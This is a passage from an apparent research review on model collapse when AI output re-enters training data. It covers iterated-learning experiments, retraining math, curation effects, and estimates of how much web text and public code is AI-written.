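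These results mean that a one-round study of a coding assistant could miss a bias that would remove an idiom within a few rounds, because programmers might still roughly reproduce the model's mix of idioms in the round studied.

### Chains of language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran a similar coin task with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model was given ten simulated flips and estimated how many of 100 more flips would land heads. That estimate set the chance of heads for the next round's ten flips. They ran 100 chains for 12 rounds each, starting from a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. Most of the final estimates were close to 0 or 100%, the opposite of what people did with coins but much like what they did with names. A chain's direction thus depends on what its learners expect in that task,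 and a model's expectations can differ from people's.

This experiment never changed GPT-4's parameters, so it measured the model's existing expectations, not the effect of retraining. The same applies to the "telephone game" experiments, in which a model repeatedly retells a text. *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) cites one that found human-like biases in which kinds of content GPT-3.5 preserved.

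*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an earlier proof by Ren and colleagues (2024) that repeated self-training strengthens a model's biases in every round, provided that the model learns from examples in its prompt roughly as a Bayesian learner would. To see which features of language change in practice, Guo and colleagues retrained two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Every learner therefore started with the same tendencies, as in the theory.

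The LLaMA model's English became more regular. Irregular verb forms declined by 42.7% over the ten generations. Rare ones disappeared first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the end. Sentence patterns also became less diverse, with the rarest quarter keeping 32% of its original diversity and the most common quarter keeping 88%. Some of this loss probably came from how the models generated text rather than how they learned, since the experiment used settings that favour likely words and cut off the least likely ones.

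Guo and colleagues also measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. This rise and fall fits a theory from research on human language, in which learning favours simple patterns and only the need to communicate keeps those patterns useful. One would not expect it from steadily growing biases alone.

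### What the need to communicate preserves

A language with one word for everything would be the easiest to learn, but it would be useless for communication. In experiments with chains of people who only learn and reproduce a language, the language can collapse towards this kind of simplicity, but people who also have to make themselves understood develop languages that are both regular and expressive. Smith and colleagues made this point in 2024 in response to Shumailov and colleagues' experiments on model collapse. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) summarises their reply as suggesting that the need to be expressive may stop models from converging on a few uninformative sentences and from producing increasingly unreadable text.

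Guo and colleagues tested a rough substitute for a listener. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether it kept its meaning in a summary. When they trained each generation on only the best 70% of passages, the structure score was still 0.48 after ten generations. Keeping a random 70% gave a score of 0.33, close to the 0.31 with no filter, so the benefit came from choosing useful passages.

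The filter was less effective at preserving harmless variety. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15.3%, presumably because "wringed" is as easy to understand as "wrung". Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a model judging passages differs from a listener who needs the information.

Code gets a stricter check from the compiler, which translates it into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Tests also check what the code does. Both help keep a chain of learners producing code that works. But if two idioms compile and pass the same tests, neither check helps preserve the rarer one, so these checks protect against broken code much better than against a model's small biases.

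Readers catch more problems than compilers do, but they also tolerate many. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) argues that human languages become more structured without losing their range of expression, whereas models tend to drop rare forms even when those forms carry meaning. In Vanmassenhove's earlier work on translation systems, the French feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared from the output. A reader could follow a sentence with the masculine form and never learn that the original was about women, so they would be less likely to object than if they couldn't understand the text.

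### People and models in the same loop

In a 2025 experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, participants learned invented words for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. They then played a game in pairs, in which one player named a picture and the other had to pick it out from several. Fifteen pairs were two people, 15 were two copies of Llama 3 70B, and 15 were one person and one copy. The players could change the words as they played.

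After the game, 84% of the labels that pairs of people produced were distinct, compared with 62% for pairs of models. The models often reused a label for several pictures even though they had been told that successful communication was important, so having to communicate does not guarantee an expressive language. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones, with shorter and more varied labels, but these pairs finished with a lower success rate than either of the other groups.

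The people's preferences were stronger and seem to have overridden the model's. A made-up chain shows the effect of that strength. Suppose models and people take turns, and each sees 10 examples from the other. The models' prior is that the newer idiom appears 80% of the time, the people's is 50%, and each prior counts as much as two extra examples. The newer idiom's share then averages about 64% after a person's turn, roughly midway between the two priors. If the people's prior counted as much as ten examples, the share would average 54%. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires all learners to have the same prior.

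People may adapt to a writing or coding assistant more than it adapts to them. In the naming game, players had to produce words themselves, and the model updated its vocabulary within its prompt after every exchange, whereas an assistant offers finished text that a person can accept with one key. The experiment lasted about 70 minutes and involved no retraining, so it shows that people can pull a shared language towards their own preferences, but not that they would do so over several generations of a product.

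### From ten examples to millions of users

These chains differ from a real assistant most obviously in the number of examples. In the worked case, learners who see 10 examples halve the gap from 50% in about four generations. With a million examples and the same prior, halving it would take almost 350,000 generations. A large model should therefore copy the existing share of a common choice, such as how to open a file, almost perfectly unless its own tendencies count for far more than two examples.

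Rare choices get much less protection. Millions of training files may contain only ten uses of a function from a little-known library. The losses in Guo and colleagues' experiment follow this pattern, since 50,000 passages contain many examples of "went" but few of "wrung".

Growing datasets can also keep a chain from drifting away from its starting point. Chazelle and Wang prove that if learners choose from a finite list of languages, a chain can keep its original language indefinitely with high probability, provided the number of examples grows. Slow growth is enough, with the same fixed number of examples added for each tenfold increase in generations. When learners estimate a quantity on a continuous scale, the samples in their proof have to grow slightly faster than the number of generations. In the file-opening case, if each learner saw twice as many examples as the one before (10,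 20, 40 and so on), the average share would level off at about 77% instead of falling to 50%. But more data preserves whatever is already in the chain, including any habit an earlier model introduced.

Real assistants also learn from many people at once. Griffiths and Kalish extended their result to a large population, but each learner there still has a single teacher. A model trained on thousands of projects can learn that some use underscores and others use capitals, and reproduce each style where it belongs, while a learner who has to settle on one answer would lose that variety. But a popular model's quirks can push the work of millions of users in the same direction, whereas the quirks of individual users mostly cancel out.

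The learners in most of these chains see only the previous learner's output. Real training sets also contain text from outside the chain, so how far a model drifts depends on how much of its training set comes from earlier models.

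## What happens when model output re-enters the training corpus

When model output re-enters the training corpus, each new model learns from a mixture of human writing and earlier models' output. Taori and Hashimoto model this as a repeated process in which each round adds m new human examples and k examples from the current model to the existing data. They track one number, called a bias statistic, and compare its value in the model's output with its value in the original human data. The statistic could be the share of healthcare workers in photos whom a model labels as nurses, or how often a model uses quotation marks.

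### Sampling and top answers

Suppose 60% of programmers name a certain kind of variable with underscores and 40% with capitals, and nothing in the surrounding code shows which they will choose. A model that samples, picking each option as often as it appeared in training, uses underscores 60% of the time and preserves the mix. A model that always gives its top answer uses underscores every time. If 80% of the new examples come from that second model and the rest from programmers whose preferences haven't changed, underscores make up 92% of the new examples (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100%).

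Showing the top answer is worse for the corpus, but it matches what the programmer wanted 60% of the time, while a sampled suggestion matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Even a sampler copies imperfectly. Let δ be the most by which a model's output can differ from its own training data on the chosen statistic. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total distortion never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m

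however many rounds follow, as long as δ doesn't grow with the dataset. If δ is 1 percentage point and models write 80% of the additions, the limit is 5 points. At that limit the corpus is 4 points off, because four fifths of what enters it is 5 points off and the rest is accurate, and each new model adds its usual 1 point.

In the first of three tasks, half the training images showed dogs, and the test measured how often a classifier answered "dog". After 90 rounds, with the model labelling 80% of the new images, the share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and the classifier had become more accurate because it had more data. Although a classifier gives only its top answer, one that fits its training data almost perfectly tends to reproduce the proportions in that data when images are ambiguous, so it behaves much like a model that samples its answers.

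In the second task, the feedback loop amplified the gender imbalance in the labels. In photos of activities with mostly female labels, such as cooking, about 70% of the people were labelled "female", but the first model already predicted that label for 90%. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, or 95% when people labelled half of the new photos. For activities with mostly male labels, the share predicted to be male also rose.

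The third task is the closest to what a writing assistant does. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, completed sentences from the web, and 80% of each round's new completions came from the model. With nucleus sampling, which picks words at random in proportion to their probability after excluding the least likely ones, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula predicted. Training the beam-search model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples, brought the final figure down to 0.8. This result fits the explanation, but the longer training isn't a practical fix because it made the model far worse at predicting text it hadn't seen.

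### How rare content disappears

Sampling preserves proportions on average, but rare items can still vanish by chance. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the next training set contains 10,000 examples. The chance that none of them includes the phrase is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. A later model trained only on a set without the phrase cannot learn it.

If a phrase appears in 1 of 10,000 training examples, and each model matches the frequencies in its training set exactly and generates the next 10,000 examples, the phrase is gone after five rounds in about 73% of cases and after ten rounds in about 84%. In the remaining 16%, it is on average about six times as common as at the start, so the average over all cases is still 1 in 10,000. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer goes through only one sequence of retraining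 rounds and cannot average over many.

This is the simplest form of early model collapse, in which models lose the tails, or improbable parts, of the original data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The main cause is that models learn from finite samples. Models can also be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure can fit them imperfectly, and these errors build up from round to round. A real language model can sometimes produce a phrase it has never seen by combining familiar parts, but it can't work out the arbitrary name of an obscure function that way.

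Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles, then repeatedly fine-tuned a new copy on the previous copy's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The output became more typical overall, but also included some text that the first model would never have produced. Performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. They generated the text with beam search, the method that amplified repetition most in Taori and Hashimoto's test, so part of the damage may come from favouring high-probability text.

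### How quickly human data corrects a model

Hardt leaves sampling noise aside and asks how fast human data pulls a model back. Suppose each training set is a fresh mixture in which a share λ comes from the current model and the rest from people. A model that learns this mixture perfectly then has

next model = (1 − λ) × human distribution + λ × current model

so each round multiplies the gap between the model and the human distribution by λ, and after t rounds λ to the power t of it remains. If people use the newer of two idioms 60% of the time and the first model uses it 20% of the time, the gap is 40 points. With λ = 0.9, it shrinks to 36 points, then 32.4, and halves in about seven rounds. With λ = 0.5 it halves every round, and with λ = 0.99 it takes 69 rounds.

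Here the people who supply human data are assumed to write without the model's influence, so the model ends up at the human share itself instead of the exaggerated share given by Hardt's log-odds formula.

The gap can still close if the human share of the data falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap eventually disappears, but if it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the gap remains permanently. With no human data at all, a model that copies its training data perfectly does not change, so the drift in the collapse experiments must come from imperfect copying or from selection.

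Correction is much slower if the developer keeps all the old data. The model's own additions match what it has already learned, so only the human additions change the model, and each round's human additions are a smaller share of the growing collection. Suppose 10% of each addition is human and the first collection is as large as each later addition. After ten rounds, 81% of the gap remains, compared with 35% for fresh mixtures with the same human share. Halving the gap takes about 1,500 rounds, and each further halving multiplies the total number of rounds by about a thousand (2^10).

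### Replacing old data or adding to it

The same slowness helps if the first collection was good. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most collapse experiments discard the earlier data after each round, whereas the internet keeps it. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both. Error on the original kind of story rose each round when the old stories were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they were kept. Part of the difference could have come from having more data, so they also tried replacing the old stories with increasingly large synthetic sets. Error still rose, though more slowly.

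They explain this with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round adds new noise. With replacement, the noise adds up, and after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the data, and because the error is squared, its noise counts for 1/i². The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

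Even with accumulation, error rose slowly in a test with images of faces. The generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. In the language test, the stories that stood in for human data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test measured drift from a clean starting set rather than from human writing.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also studies regression but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion: even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model. The two results are compatible. In the example above, accumulation left the error at 1.55 times the original, whereas ten batches of real data would have cut it to a tenth of the original or less. The error stays bounded, but it is at least 15 times what the same amount of real data would have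 achieved. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse by comparison with the same amount of real data, so the accumulating models would have collapsed under its definition.

Much of the dispute is about how to define collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counted eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The paper reporting the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. *Position* predicts that large models will not fail catastrophically under current practice but will lose some rare content. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments.) In the simplest model of sampling, the time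 until only one item is left grows with the size of the dataset, and at today's scale it would take trillions of generations. Rare items disappear much sooner, like the phrase with a 37% chance of vanishing in one round.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that other researchers think accumulation only delays collapse. The kind of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in a single round of training, mixing in model-written rephrasings of existing text could help considerably. Textbook-style text a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

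For code, the recent evidence comes from the harsher setting, in which model output replaces human data. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, fine-tuned four code models for five rounds on their own programs, with no new human code. All four got worse. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, for example, solved 37.2% of a standard set of Python problems at the start and 4.3% at the end. Each round used only 5,000 programs, so the study shows how badly replacement can affect small models. Its results may not apply to a developer who keeps years of human code in the training data.

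Accumulation seems the better description of pretraining, since developers don't delete old web pages and repositories when they train a new model. But they do filter and sample the data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that error also appears to stabilise when models train on a sample of the accumulated data, though they add that no one had proved this. I therefore think the gradual loss of uncommon idioms is a more realistic concern than models that stop working.

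### What users choose to keep

In practice, people publish the model output they like and delete the rest, so the corpus receives a filtered sample rather than the unselected output assumed so far. The image generator Midjourney, for example, produces four images per request, and a public dataset contains the ones users chose to enlarge.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model produces K options, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Users are more likely to pick options with a higher reward, a number for how much they like something. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises every round, by an amount that depends on how much the options still differ in reward. The process stops only when all the output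 has the highest reward the first model could reach and everything people liked even slightly less has disappeared.

The loop therefore has much the same effect as reinforcement learning from human ratings, although no one writes down a reward or records the rejected options. Developers using that method normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When K is very large, t rounds of curation have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t, so the effective penalty weakens with every round.

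A small preference is enough. Suppose a model writes two idioms equally often and shows users two suggestions at a time. When the suggestions differ, 55% of users pick the newer idiom. If p is the newer idiom's current share, its next share is

p + 0.1 × p × (1 − p)

The newer idiom's share rises from 50% to 52.5% in one round, passes 90% after 22 rounds and reaches about 99% after 45, even though 45% of users would still pick the older idiom. Sampling does not prevent this, because users choose after the model has produced its output.

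Ferbach and colleagues observed the same effect with a generator of small images in ten categories. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. They then rewarded any image a classifier could recognise with confidence, whatever its category. The mix of categories still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A preference for readable code could likewise favour one idiom without anyone intending it.

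Human data limits the drift but doesn't remove the preference. If half of each training set in the two-idiom example came from people who use both idioms equally, the newer one would settle at 52.5%. If only a tenth did, it would settle at about 69%. In the image experiment, a mixture with one third curated output kept the categories roughly even, but the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays close to the human data when the curated share is below 1/K, where K is the number of options users choose from. With four options, the limit is a quarter. Their proof doesn't cover larger shares, though drift may stay small there too, as it did in the image experiment if K was more than three.

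These results assume that users have fixed tastes and pick honestly. Wei and colleagues let tastes change as the model changes, and list both drifting preferences and lost diversity as risks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator against people who deliberately picked misleading examples.

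The filter also has to stay independent of the model. Song and colleagues compared code that had passed a compiler with code that the model had rated highly. By the fifth round, 90% of the programs that passed the compiler check ran without error, compared with 32% of those the model rated highly. The model's ratings of its own code rose while its test results fell. But neither filter stopped the decline, and neither led to consistently better results on the final tests, so running without error is not enough to make a program good training data.

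When programmers reject a coding assistant's suggestion and type their own code, that code also ends up in the published file, where it works like a supply of human data. The size of that supply depends on how much published text and code already comes from models.

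## How much published text and code is written with AI

Researchers set the share of model-generated data in model collapse experiments, but they have to estimate it for the web and public code because nobody records it. They run AI detectors on the text, count words that models use unusually often, or look for traces that AI tools leave in a project's files. All three methods miss some AI output, and the first two can also count human text as AI text.

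### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of detector in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Open Pangram is a small language model trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is, because AI-generated text tends to be more predictable.

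A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI text that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human text that it flags by mistake. The pages it flags come from both groups:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 23% of pages, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the true share is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 24%. Out of 1,000 pages, 240 contain AI text, and the detector flags 192 of them. It also flags 38 of the 760 human pages, for a total of 230. The 48 missed pages and 38 false positives nearly cancel here, but such errors don't in general. If no pages contained AI text, the same detector would still flag 5% of them.

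The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. With 23% of pages flagged, a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 5% would lower the estimate to 19%, and a sensitivity of 60% instead of 80% would raise it to 33%.

Visokay and colleagues measured how often the AI-text detector Open Pangram gave false positives on web pages collected before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. To check that these were mistakes, the researchers ran a commercial detector from the same company on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged.

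Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires text known to come from AI. Open Pangram appeared to catch 90% of fully AI-generated English text, but only about 73% when the researchers excluded a benchmark that overlapped with its training data. Using the higher figure would have understated the amount of AI text on the web by roughly 20%. In other languages, the detector caught only 36%.

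### Telltale words and traces

Excess-vocabulary methods estimate the share of AI text in a collection without classifying individual documents. They compare how often certain words appear now with how often they would appear in human writing. Suppose a word appears in 0.2% of human-written abstracts and 5.2% of AI-written ones. If it now appears in 1.2% of all abstracts, AI wrote about 20% of them, since (1.2 − 0.2) / (5.2 − 0.2) = 0.2. Liang and colleagues, cited by Visokay and colleagues, applied this idea to scientific papers, inferring the share of AI-modified text from shifts in the frequencies of many words at once.

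Estimates based on word frequency can be wrong because the baseline rates in human and AI text can both change. If people pick up a word from AI text, the estimate will be too high. If newer models use the word less, it will be too low. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, counted several such features on web pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. From early 2024 to early 2026, a set of typical AI words such as "delve" and "tapestry" went from 25.7 to 26.0 uses per 10,000 words, while em dashes more than doubled, from 5.3 to 11.2. An estimate based on the words would have shown almost no growth in AI use, while one based on em dashes would have shown a great deal.

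Code offers another kind of evidence because programmers save their work in commits, which record an author and a short message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sorts the traces of AI tools into four types. An agent may commit under its own account, sign the commit message (for example, by naming itself as co-author), or add a tag to the programmer's name. Other tools leave only a configuration file, which indicates that someone set up the tool but not which lines it wrote. A signature is usually clearer evidence than a detector's score, but a missing signature is only weak evidence that no AI was used, because many tools never leave one.

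### All web pages and new web pages

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training data. The pages came from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text. The researchers allowed error rates to differ between kinds of page and weighted the sample to match the whole archive.

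By one estimate, about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the sites most central to the web's network of links, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. On the least central sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, it was 27.5%. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

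The reported margin of error, from 22.9% to 24.4%, is too narrow because it depends on an assumption about the detectors' error rates. A rise in flagged pages since 2022 could mean more AI text or more detector mistakes on human text, and the data can't fully separate the two. The main analysis assumes that the error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Variations on that assumption gave estimates of 22.3% to 24.2%. Assuming that the rates never changed gave 27.7%, but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift continually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. Such drift is plausible, since people who adopt a model's phrasing may write text that a detector mistakes for the model's.

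The second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram. The finding that AI text is more common on less central sites is firmer, because it held whether or not the researchers allowed the error rates to change.

Bestvater and colleagues arrived at a much lower figure with Open Pangram. They found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of English pages in July 2026, without correcting for errors. The correction alone can't explain the gap. According to the methodology page of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Combining that rate with a sensitivity of 73% would raise the 10% to only about 13%, still far below Visokay and colleagues' 33% for pages in English only. (This is a rough check, since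 the two teams used different thresholds.)

Much of the difference probably comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and removed menus and other standard page elements. They calculate that, without those steps, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

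Both figures cover pages of any age, including many older than ChatGPT. Among English pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that a program can read, and they aren't a random sample. However, a study of the Internet Archive by Dolezal and colleagues, which Pew Research Center also cites, found the same share among newly published websites.

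Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports an even higher share, but for a narrower category. Graphite, a marketing agency, took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and counted those that were mostly AI-generated. Their share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. The three detectors it used wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of older articles and missed 1.1% of AI articles, so correcting for these errors would barely change the result. But Graphite measured the miss rate only on articles straight from a model, not on drafts that people had then edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI.

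| Source | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, any age, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 35% |
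| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | 50% |

The AI-written share of all pages can rise while the share among new articles stays at 50%, because new pages contain more AI text than older ones. This alone wouldn't explain why growth sped up after January 2025. AI use in other kinds of page, such as product descriptions, may have caught up with its use in articles, or site owners may have used AI to rewrite existing pages.

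For a developer who retrains on a complete new snapshot, the relevant figure is the AI-written share of all pages. For one who adds recent pages to an old collection, it is the higher share among recent pages. By Taori and Hashimoto's formula, if half of each addition is model-written, the total distortion is at most twice the copying error of a single round. The formula assumes that the model has not influenced the other half.

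### Code that AI wrote or signed

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) made the broadest estimate for code in *Who is using AI to code?*. They trained a detector on Python functions, with most of the human examples dating from 2018. For the AI examples, one model described each human function in English and a second model wrote new code from the description, so that the detector wouldn't merely learn that people and models had worked on different tasks. On functions it hadn't seen before, the detector rated a random AI example as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one about 96% of the time.

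The researchers then applied the detector to 31 million functions from public projects on GitHub. By December 2024, AI had written about 30% of the functions that US programmers created or substantially changed. The shares were 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. Among US programmers, those new to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 28%. These numbers cover one programming language and are now two years old, so they predate most of the growth in coding agents.

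Detectors for code can also fail badly. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on eight active open-source projects, using a snapshot from each October between 2021 and 2025. The share of code it flagged fell overall, and fell substantially in two Google projects, Go-github and Guava, even though programmers' use of AI rose enormously. GitHub Copilot was only a few months old in October 2021, so humans must have written most of the code flagged that year. Much of the flagged code was in tests, which are often repetitive, and the detector may have misclassified it for that reason.

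Ji and colleagues had no labelled examples from the eight projects and stress that their results are only a proxy for AI use. They used a separate dataset to set the thresholds for comments, the notes that programmers write inside code. Their counts imply that the eight comment detectors wrongly flagged between 16% and 56% of the human comments in that dataset. The worst detector flagged 65% of the AI comments, only 9 points more than its share of human comments. Correcting an estimate for these errors means dividing by that difference, so a mistake of one point in the flagged share would change the corrected estimate by more than 11 points.

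Counting traces of AI use avoids this problem but misses some of that use. Khosravani and Mockus searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found 850,157 in the October 2025 snapshot by combining several methods. Searching only for the agent's account found 28,154, about 3% of that total. Even that total is a minimum, and it doesn't measure the share of code the agent wrote, because a commit may contain one line or thousands.

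Which tools seem popular also depends on whether researchers search commits or pull requests. OpenAI's Codex is the largest agent in a separate dataset of pull requests but hardly appears in commit records. Counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the Claude Code adopters that the commit search found.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public repositories for AI projects from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests with traceable AI use rose from zero in early 2024 to 17% by the second quarter of 2026, which they call a minimum. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The gap between these figures doesn't show how much AI use goes untraced in public projects, because those companies are unusually heavy users and most of their code is private.

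### Accepted suggestions look like typed text

None of these methods can distinguish accepted completions from text that programmers typed themselves, because they commit both under their own names. Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's configuration file in 92,276 projects in December 2024, but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. They found Cursor's configuration file in 28,909 projects, but no commits with traces of Cursor.

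Detectors don't measure how much of a document came from completions, because a completion may be only a few words long, while Open Pangram needs at least 50 words and gives one score to the whole document. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on documents with a known share of AI-written text. The detector Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI-written, while the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than a quarter AI-written. A finding that 24% of pages contain AI text therefore doesn't mean that AI wrote 24% of the words.

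A provider can calculate its assistant's share of new code from its own logs, as Tencent did. To measure the assistant's share of public code, the provider would have to match its records of accepted suggestions to the files users eventually upload.

Until someone does this, it is risky to treat everything a detector leaves unflagged as human-written, because an unflagged file may contain dozens of lines accepted from an AI assistant.

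### From web pages to training data

The share of AI text in a crawl (one snapshot of the web) can also differ from its share in a training set built from that crawl, because developers filter the pages and may use some sources more heavily than others. Suppose 24% of pages contain AI text. If a filter keeps 40% of those pages and 80% of the rest, pages with AI text make up 14% of what remains. If the two rates are swapped, they make up 39%.

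A filter that favours well-connected sites would remove many AI pages, since these are most common on poorly connected sites, but one that favours long, fluent text might raise their share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with at least 300 words contain AI text, compared with 15% of those with fewer than 150. Long pages also contribute more words to a training set, so counting pages may understate how much of the training text comes from pages with AI writing.

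Developers also add material that isn't in Common Crawl, such as code repositories and synthetic text. Some may use detectors or watermarks to screen out other AI text. A developer could estimate the share of AI text that remains by running a detector on the finished training set and applying the same correction for false positives. It would have to measure the false-positive rate again on old pages that passed the same filters, because filtering also changes the mix of human text.

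## Whether code and prose are becoming more alike

About a quarter of web pages may contain AI text, but that text could be as varied as the writing it replaces. To find out whether web pages have become more alike, researchers compare large collections of documents from before and after assistants became common. The answer depends partly on how they measure variety.

### Measuring variety

Suppose four programmers each have their own way of opening a file and never use another. They then start using an assistant that usually suggests the first programmer's way but sometimes suggests the others. Soon all four open 70% of their files the first way and 10% in each of the other three ways.

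The simplest measure is the share of the leading pattern, which rises from 25% to 70% of all files. Entropy takes every pattern into account and is highest when all are equally common. It is easier to interpret as an effective number of patterns:

effective number = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

where p is the share of each pattern. Four equally common patterns give an effective number of 4, and a single pattern gives 1. Pairwise similarity compares two documents at a time and averages over many pairs. Here it could be the chance that two files by different programmers match.

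| | Before | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the leading pattern, all files | 25% | 70% |
| Effective number, one programmer's files | 1 | 2.6 |
| Effective number, all files | 4 | 2.6 |
| Chance that files by two programmers match | 0% | 52% |

Each programmer's code becomes more varied, while code from different programmers becomes more alike. Researchers would therefore find a rise or a fall in variety depending on whether they measured it within each person's code or between people.

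### How programmers name things

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) examined names in code from public GitHub repositories in six programming languages. It described each repository with 27 numbers, such as the average length of its function names and the share of its variables in snake_case (file_name) or camelCase (fileName).

Among repositories created in September 2025, those whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool had longer names in all six languages. Their Python function names averaged 16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in the other repositories. They also followed each language's usual naming style more closely. In Python, 80% of their function names used snake_case, compared with 73% in the other repositories, and in Java 86% used camelCase, compared with 78%.

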